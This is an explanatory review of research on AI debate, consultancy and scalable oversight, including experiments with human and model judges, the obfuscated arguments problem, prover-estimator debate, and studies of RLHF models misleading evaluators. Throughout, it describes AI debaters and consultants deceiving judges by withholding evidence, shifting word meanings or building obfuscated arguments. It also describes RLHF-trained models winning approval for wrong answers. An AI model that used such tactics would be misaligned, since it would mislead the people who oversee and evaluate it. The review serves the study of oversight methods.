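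The two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each argument. They also kept only the better half of 32 trial judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges picked the right answer 72.2% of the time with the quotations, arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time with only the quotations. When the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, because two people who checked a sample of the arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for right answers higher than those for wrong ones.

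These judges had an effort gap, because they could have found the answer by reading the story for half an hour. A link to the right passage saved them much of that work, and once they had read the passage, they had little use for someone else's account of it. The comparison was also strict, in that the baseline included quotations from both sides of the debate. Later studies count quotations as part of what debate provides. By that standard, the single-turn debates helped a little, since judges who saw everything did 1 to 5 points better than judges who saw only the story.

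### Human debaters and a price for each round

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging, including twelve members of a university debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. The judge first read the question and two answers and gave the probability that each was right. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the debaters and judge took turns speaking, and the judge could ask questions, say what was still unclear and revise the probabilities.

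A debater's statement could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The software highlighted words taken directly from the story, so debaters could not invent quotations, but they could leave out context. In 91% of debates the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55%, so judges brought almost no knowledge of their own.

The judge also decided when to stop, and received this score:

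S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately with no idea (p = 0.5) scores −1. Before the penalty for length, a judge who puts 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Confident mistakes lower the score so much that judges do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. The score did not affect the judges' hourly pay, but a leaderboard ranked them by it.

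Suppose a judge is 90% sure of the correct answer. If the judge stops now, the score is log₂(0.9), or −0.152. Another round subtracts 0.05, so it raises the score only if log₂(p) rises above −0.102, which happens when p, the judge's confidence in the correct answer, exceeds about 93%.

The judge does not know that the answer is right, however, and has to allow for a 10% chance of a heavy loss. The expected score of a judge with confidence p, before the penalty, is:

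p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A well-calibrated judge's expected score is −0.469 at 90% confidence and −0.419 at about 91.5%, so a rise of about 1.5 percentage points is enough to offset the 0.05 penalty for another round. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with this calculation in mind, hoping that judges would continue until they were very confident or had nothing more to learn. A round is worth the penalty if it provides more than 0.05 bits of information on average, where one bit is the difference between a coin toss and certainty.

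### What the opponent added

| Format | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that when an opponent fails to refute a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it. Nobody checks a consultant's claims, so the consultant has to support them with more quotations. The researchers estimate that a judge who had read the whole story would agree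 with the official answers about 92.5% of the time.

The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. After the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference between the two formats was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Only the human debates provided more than 0.05 bits per round. In the other formats, judges would have scored higher on average by stopping immediately at 50%. In human consultancies, judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, so reporting 74% confidence every time would have earned them an average of about −0.83 before the penalty. They actually averaged slightly below −1, because they were sometimes very confident in wrong answers. Judges were overconfident in human debates too. When they finished at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

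When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 seldom engaged with its opponent's points, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges as a consultant, so an opponent had little to add. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% where a person did. They were right in only 74% of consultancies where GPT-4 defended the right answer.

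### Debates between more persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds and could use verified quotations from the story. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that had not seen the story chose the version most likely to persuade a judge. The team trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

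| Accuracy | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without help or the story | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 47 questions, while the 60% baseline comes from a different set of 24. The judges were equally accurate whether they read a debate as a finished transcript or could question the debaters between rounds.

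It is unclear why Michael's team saw no such advantage with GPT-4. The stronger model and the selection of arguments don't fully explain the difference, because debate beat consultancy even in a first trial by Khan's team that used ordinary GPT-4 and no selection. Michael and colleagues suggest they may not have worked on their prompts enough. They also had only 163 GPT-4 sessions, so they could have missed a real advantage of several points.

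Khan and colleagues then tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They created 20 debaters from four models by varying how many arguments each model could choose from and whether it revised them after criticism. The debaters played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and the researchers rated them with the Elo system used in chess. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a high rating.

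When the researchers selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness in the same way, the judge's accuracy fell instead. The selection helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. In debate, this selection for approval made the two opposing advisers more informative, which is encouraging for debate as a way to train models, although choosing among 16 arguments is much weaker pressure than training.

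Those results all come from model judges, and there is less evidence from human judges. People were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models than when judging GPT-4-Turbo debates, but their accuracy was almost the same for two weaker models with very different ratings. The models' earlier training in honesty also complicates the results, because debaters assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which makes the judge's task too easy. Khan's team reduced the problem by choosing wrong answers that readers had found plausible.

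### Missing text or deception?

These judges were at a disadvantage because they had not read the story, and no debate did better than letting them read it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 76% after a debate and 92.5% when it had the text. Kenton and colleagues compared debates in which the article was hidden from the judge with letting the judge read it. They used three sets of questions, and every one of their model judges did best when it read the article.

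Much of the help also seems to have come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the arguments from debates and consultancies with a model judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish's judges, who could look at the story, had also gained from quotations but not from arguments.

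Besides not having read the text, judges often faced someone who was trying to mislead them. One side of every debate defended a wrong answer, and so did half of the consultants. In Michael's experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, so consultancy should have worked better than debate if judges had only needed more of the text. Judges needed the particular passage that a dishonest consultant would not show them, and in a debate the opponent had a reason to find it.

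For Khan's human judges, accuracy rose by 18 points from no help to consultancy, and by another 10 from consultancy to debate. The 18 points can't be neatly attributed to added knowledge and the 10 to protection against deception, because the opponent in a debate exposes a deception by supplying more of the text. If one adviser argues for a blood thinner and leaves out the patient's kidney test, an opponent who quotes the test both informs the judge and exposes the omission.

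The experiments therefore include a real adversarial gap, but only one in which the deception worked by withholding text, an equally able opponent had read the same text, and the judge could understand any passage and trust that it was genuine. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. Quoting a kidney result would also do little for the patient's son, who does not know what it means, unless the debaters could explain it in a way he could check. Short quotations also do not help much when a deception depends on an argument too long to check.

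### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every session with human debaters or consultants in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and noted the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. Judges also overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of these debates, and in 33% they stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds.

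The percentages imply only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in 161 wrong verdicts. The honest debater chose poor quotations in 67% of the misjudged debates, and the judge failed to extract key evidence in 74% of the misjudged consultancies. A judge who asks a consultant for contrary evidence and receives none cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists.

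Michael's team expects more skilled honest debaters to miss less evidence and more skilled consultants to hide it better. Human debaters used evidence better than GPT-4 did, and replacing GPT-4 with people made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, which fits this prediction. However, neither change in accuracy was statistically significant.

The prediction for debate is also less secure than the one for consultancy, because dishonest debaters would improve too. The error analysis is better at finding ways for the honest side to improve, because it is much easier to see which quotation an honest debater should have used in a lost debate than which lie a cleverer opponent might have told in a debate the honest side won. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be successful dishonest strategies their debaters never discovered.

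More skill may not fix every mistake by the honest side. In 26% of the wrongly judged debates in Khan's study, quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer, for example because it depended on the story as a whole. But when Khan's team combined several judges' answers and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This could be because different judges overlooked different things, or because the debates varied in quality.

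### Debates with nothing hidden

If debate helps mainly by giving judges access to a text, it should help less when judges can see everything the debaters can. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with language models as judges, not people. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine sources, with four models as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest answered better with debate than unaided.

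The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when no text was hidden from the judge and the questions covered mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. The weakest judge did worse than it did alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, so that advantage does not show that debate helps judges do better than they would alone.

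Khan and colleagues also got poor results before they settled on stories the judge could not read. On nine of ten tests, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered the questions directly. Claude 2 did not improve when it judged debates between copies of GPT-4, a stronger model. A judge that can already attempt the question may rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that training prepares models much better for answering questions than for judging arguments.

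Kenton's team also looked at cases where the model defended the answer it preferred. On questions with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time. A judge with only one adviser was about as likely to be convinced by a wrong answer as by a right one. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge rejected many more wrong answers but also some right ones. Since most of the answers were right, judges with a single adviser were more accurate overall on these questions. Deferring to the adviser raised their average accuracy but left them little able to notice errors, as in several experiments with people and chat assistants.

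More recent models have had better results in debates without any hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a second copy of the model chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks, whose solutions the researchers checked with tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. In the baseline, the model defended its own solution without a critic.

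Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. Their score averaged the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge could not score well by accepting every solution. Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and lowered their false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. For one of these three, the gain in score fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairs showed no significant change.

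The successful pairs met two conditions: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. With a critic, it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. The two unsuccessful pairs met neither condition, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more.

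When the judge can read the program, a critic can help by supplying an input that makes it fail. Finding that input may be difficult, but the judge only has to work through one example to check it. This is closer to the help CriticGPT gave human reviewers than to a contest between an honest debater and a liar. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the model defended its own solution, which might be wrong by mistake, and the critic was free to agree. The experiment removed deliberate deception along with the hidden text, so its gains show little about the adversarial gap.

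Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for debates of one and two turns.

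These results help explain why debate worked for Michael's judges and not for Parrish's. Michael and colleagues point to three differences. Their judges could continue a debate for as long as they wanted, could ask questions, and could not see the story. Khan's human judges did no better when they could ask questions, and extra rounds have made little difference to model judges, so the hidden story is the most likely reason. Longer debates may matter more to people than to models, though, since some of Michael's judges went wrong by stopping after one round.

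Judges can also lack knowledge because they are unfamiliar with the subject. Carro and colleagues tested people who knew little about the subjects under debate and hid nothing from them, and these judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The weak results from model judges may therefore be better evidence about those models than about people who are unfamiliar with a subject.

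## Human debates on physics problems and arguments too long to check

A debater who has read a story can often expose a wrong answer by quoting the right passage, but in physics a debater may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. In *Debate update*, they call it the obfuscated arguments problem and report that they found no rule that fixed it.

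### Physics puzzles for judges who know little physics

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of physical ideas but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. As usual, one debater defended the right answer, while a dishonest debater defended a wrong one and could mislead the judge in any way the rules allowed.

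The researchers had also tried questions about texts that the judge could see only in quotations. They preferred physics because the judge would have to follow unfamiliar and confusing ideas, as they expected people judging very capable AI systems would need to do. Quotations could not make up for the judges' unfamiliarity with physics, and the dishonest debater made evaluation harder by trying to mislead them.

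Researchers and contractors acted as debaters, and sometimes one researcher played both sides. The first judges were online workers, who often paid too little attention. Later, the team accepted only judges who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These people could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the puzzles alone.

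The team first planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy without help and after reading a single explanation. It dropped these comparisons when even capable judges who questioned the debaters for about an hour did not reliably find the right answer. It then aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The researchers spent their time looking for ways to cheat and changing the rules to prevent them.

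### How the rules changed

In the early debates, debaters took turns writing short messages about whatever they liked. Dishonest ones avoided awkward questions by pretending not to understand them or by asking new ones. The team then required both debaters to support their answers with separate claims that the opponent could dispute. Each new round covered only one disputed claim, and the judge decided the debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

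Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. For example, a debater could claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first count, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Either list looks fine alone, but together they count 5 twice. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air inside it, a debater could similarly switch between using "the iceberg" to include the air and using it to mean only the ice.

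The team added cross-examination, which lets a debater ask an earlier copy of the opponent what a word means. The copy does not know which claim is now in dispute. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second claim is false. If it answers that the phrase includes 5, the two groups overlap and the total is wrong. An AI debater is easy to copy, but human debaters had to go back to an earlier point in the debate or bring in a teammate who had seen only the beginning.

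Barnes and Christiano list several smaller repairs:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| True claims together suggest something false | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next claim costs a small part of the score |
| A debater exaggerates a probability | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are |
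| Debaters disagree about what the puzzle means | Someone who has not seen the debate explains the question |

The rule about probabilities was necessary because a debater could win by exaggerating. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the exaggerated figure looks better 98% of the time.

The evidence for these changes is qualitative. Barnes and Christiano publish example arguments and their own account of what went wrong, but no accuracy figures for any set of rules, so readers can't tell how often judges were right or how much each new rule helped. Informal trials are better at showing that a rule fails than that it works. One trick that a dishonest debater can repeat reveals a loophole, but a rule that stops the trick may leave other loopholes open.

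### An error that neither debater can find

Barnes played both sides in one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, led to the wrong answer. A simpler argument, based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, contradicted that answer. But she could not find the mistake in the Bernoulli argument, so as the honest debater she did not know which step to challenge.

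An obfuscated argument works like this:

1. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a large number of claims.
2. At least one claim must be false, but neither debater knows which.
3. The honest debater has other reasons to think the answer is false, but can only object that each claim has a small chance of being wrong.
4. The judge examines one of the claims and almost always finds it correct.

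The judge cannot reject every long argument that an opponent suspects of hiding a mistake, because a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who doubts it but cannot point to an error.

Barnes and Christiano show with a little logic that such arguments are easy to construct. Let F be the false answer, and let A be something that neither debater can find out, such as whether a coin in a sealed box shows heads. The dishonest debater makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims is false, but nobody can tell which without opening the box. (In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false.)

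The debater can then defend each claim in a similar way, using a new unknown each time. There are four claims after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, and in both cases exactly one is false. A judge would find coins in boxes suspicious, so in a real debate the unknowns have to be relevant to the question. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing claims that sound like something an honest debater would say and that have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

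### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that all look alike, and one of them is flawed. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of finding the flaw. If the judge began with no idea whether the argument was sound, ten successful checks would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3%

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed, a judge who checks steps at random would have to check 500 for an even chance of finding it. If 100 of the steps were flawed, ten checks would find at least one about 65% of the time. Random checks are therefore useful for short arguments and for arguments that fail only when many of their steps are wrong.

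If a critique model reports that step 637 is wrong, the judge can check one step instead of 1,000. With an obfuscated argument, the judge still faces an effort gap, since they could check every step given enough time. But the honest debater hasn't found the flaw either, so it can't tell the judge where to look, just as an early CriticGPT couldn't help judges with bugs it had missed.

Neither debater knows where the flaw is, so the dishonest one is not hiding its location, as a dishonest consultant may hide a quotation. The honest debater is more like the OpenAI model that could detect that a summary was probably flawed but left the flaw out of its critique. An expert may distrust a line of reasoning because similar approaches have gone wrong before. This can be a good reason for the expert to doubt it, but it gives the judge nothing to check.

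The physics debates suggest that an honest debater can have all the information and the right answer and still be unable to refute a false argument. The reading-comprehension studies could hardly have revealed this problem, because when honest debaters lost an argument about a story, the passage they needed was often in the text, and a more careful debater could have found it.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They published three examples and two incomplete honest arguments for correct answers. Both honest arguments were also long, and one had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The debaters disagreed most about one of its final claims, in which the honest debater's confidence was close to 100% and the opponent's was 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge would often have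 needed to be at least 99% sure, which is difficult for someone who knows little physics.

However, the researchers did not report how often judges accepted the obfuscated arguments. A reader asked whether other experts had been able to find the flaws, but according to a reply under the post, the team had not tested this systematically. A better physicist might have found some of the flaws quickly. The trials give good reason to take the problem seriously, but they cannot show how often it would arise between capable AI systems, which might be better than people at both finding flaws and hiding them.

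### Writing out every step

The judge's time is not the main obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one debater writes out a computation with s simple steps and the other points to an error, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For 1,024 steps, that is 13 bits. Ten identify the disputed step, and three give its result and the two values it uses. But the calculation assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always finds the error.

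Three of the same researchers, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, had earlier dropped that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their method, the first debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second debater goes through all of them and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example above, the second debater does 1,000 checks and the judge does one.

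In this method, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument's steps requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The method avoids obfuscation by assuming that debaters can accurately predict how a person would judge every step. An honest debater can then find any flaw by checking the steps one at a time, which the honest side in the physics debates could not do.

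The method also allows for some disagreement between people. For example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning might have to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. It would estimate the share of people, perhaps three quarters, who would call a given study flawed. If its opponent challenges the estimate, human raters judge the study, and the model wins if their answers are close enough to its estimate. The final conclusion must not depend too strongly on small errors in these estimates.

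A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. The published method needs about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one challenge, even if an error in the estimates never changes the probability of the final conclusion by more than the size of that error. A practical version would need far fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people consistently misjudge certain steps, in which case asking more people would only confirm the mistake.

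The requirement to write everything out may be even harder to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, points out that an AI system may solve a problem using shortcuts that people cannot judge. If its solution has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, the full argument would have a million steps. Justifying only one of the original steps, chosen by the opponent, would cut the total to 2,000, but it would also bring back the obfuscated arguments problem, because the opponent would have to know which original step is wrong.

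### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides the argument into claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge.

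Suppose the prover divides the flawed 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each of these into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten steps. Neither side knows where the mistake is, but the estimator thinks the answer is wrong. It therefore gives the answer a low probability and each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being right. The prover earns points by finding a probability that is badly wrong, but whichever part it chooses is probably sound, so the estimator's 10% doubt is only a small error. The doubt falls to 1% for each smaller part in the next round and 0.1% for each step in the last, so the prover gains very little from hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

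An honest prover who knows that every claim is true can do better. If the estimator gives a true answer a low probability, the prover can follow the claims the estimator gets most wrong. Eventually the estimator must contradict its earlier probabilities or lose when a person judges the final claim. The rewards grow each round, so a win late in the debate outweighs earlier losses.

This works only if the argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the answer. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The favourable studies remain a majority unless critics overturn at least a quarter of them, so the conclusion survives a few mistakes. A 1,000-step proof is not stable, because one false step ruins it. A doubt of only 0.1% about each step could leave the whole proof almost certainly wrong, if no two steps are ever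 wrong together.

Prover-estimator debate therefore rejects some correct arguments. If a sound argument and an obfuscated one both depend on every step being right, the protocol cannot distinguish them, so it rewards neither. This is the same difficulty that troubled Barnes and Christiano. An honest prover can still win by finding a different, stable argument for the same answer. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, which would leave debate for questions with less exact evidence.

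The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover has the correct answer to every claim it makes and that people judge the final claims correctly. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and the extra computation grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, so it does not ensure a correct verdict in every debate. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the right answers, so developers would have to find another way to train one. In July 2026, the researchers published a version that corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

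### Tests without human judges

No published experiments appear to test either method with human judges. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies proofs given by a single AI system, still describes obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to act as prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY. Larger language models judged the final claims, on the assumption that a person with ordinary reading skills could easily have judged them too. The training did not work, as the estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60% and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a published example, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the story.

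These results provide little evidence about whether the method prevents obfuscation, because the main models had only about a billion parameters, the debates were short, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. However, they show that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not be enough to teach a model to debate well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports better results from a different form of debate training on mathematics, but that experiment also used a language model as the judge.

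A test with people could use equally long arguments, some sound and others with one flaw planted by the experimenters. The debaters would have to be unable to find the flaw in the time allowed, and the researchers would need to count how often judges accepted flawed arguments and rejected sound ones. Either method would ask the judge to decide only one small claim, so the experiment would also have to test whether people understand such a claim outside its original argument. In OpenAI's physics debates, separating claims from their context made it easier for dishonest debaters to change what their words meant.

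## Evaluating models trained to win approval

Consultancy, in which an adviser often has to defend a wrong answer, is a weak stand-in for RLHF. An adviser told to mislead gets one attempt at each question and has to guess what will convince the judge, which GPT-4 did badly in Michael's experiment. A model trained on people's approval can learn to mislead without being told to, because it makes thousands of attempts and the training reinforces whatever people accept.

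Suppose a model makes 1,000 treatment recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and doctors notice 80 of the wrong ones but miss 20, a false positive rate of 20%. Training on the doctors' approval discourages only the mistakes they notice. If it removes 70 of those 80, then 30 wrong recommendations remain and the doctors still miss 20 of them. Their false positive rate rises to 67%, even though the model has become more accurate and no more persuasive. Training could also make wrong recommendations more persuasive, so that doctors miss mistakes they used to catch. An experiment can check for this by comparing wrong outputs on the same questions before and after training.

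### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using human evaluators. It used two small models, one to answer reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY and one to solve programming problems. On each reading-comprehension question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice.

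The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The correlation between this reward and an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

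Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per reading question and could read the story as they worked. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. The researchers had already dropped applicants who blindly agreed with the model or worked carelessly. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

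| Change after training | Reading, reward from story judgements | Reading, reward from ChatbotArena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely increased. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

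Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators of the reading answers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained.

As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness, measured by the answer key and the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had when the reward imitated human approval. The larger rise therefore depended on the type of reward, not on reinforcement learning alone.

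Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately built to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen's programming model. A detector that catches deliberate deception may therefore miss errors in a model trained to win approval. However, a small model's internal activity may contain no information about whether its program is wrong, in which case a probe has nothing to detect.

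### What the model could not see

The reading experiments had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that neither reward model saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, because the code cut each prompt to a few hundred tokens when a typical story had about 5,000. When asked to compare the full and shortened texts, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.

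A model in this position can't learn to give right answers, and its reward model couldn't identify them anyway. The model can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. With the ChatbotArena reward, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original setup had drifted from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but it stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the full story.

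Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is true, but it is a poor reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question. The published paper also did not mention the restriction and presented the setup as ordinary training.

Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the original evaluation, people accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, whatever caused the model to write them. The criticism mainly undermines the claim that normal RLHF would produce such a model. It affects the programming result less, because truncation affected only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

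Even the critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while misleading language became more common. Those ratings measure how much evaluators liked an answer, so they can't show how often anyone mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

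### Was it the time limit or the training?

Even without the flaw in the training, the experiment could not have shown why evaluators failed, because the researchers varied the training but gave every evaluator the same time limit for a given task. The training also made wrong programs more complex, so evaluators could check less of each one in ten minutes. Some of the 18-point rise in the false positive rate may come from this shortage of time, and some from mistakes that evaluators would have missed even with an hour.

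More time would probably help a lot with the reading questions, since half an hour is enough to read the whole story. But evaluators who saw the model's argument first might still be influenced by it as they read. Recchia's participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after twenty minutes of research.

The evaluators had no AI assistance. If a critique model had found an input on which a program failed, they might not have had to guess which tests to write. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance, with the exception of OpenAI's summary study, has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. No published study appears to have shown the outputs of Wen and colleagues' models to judges with AI assistance or to judges without a time limit.

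### Training solutions to be easy to check

Training can make outputs hard to evaluate even when it doesn't reward persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

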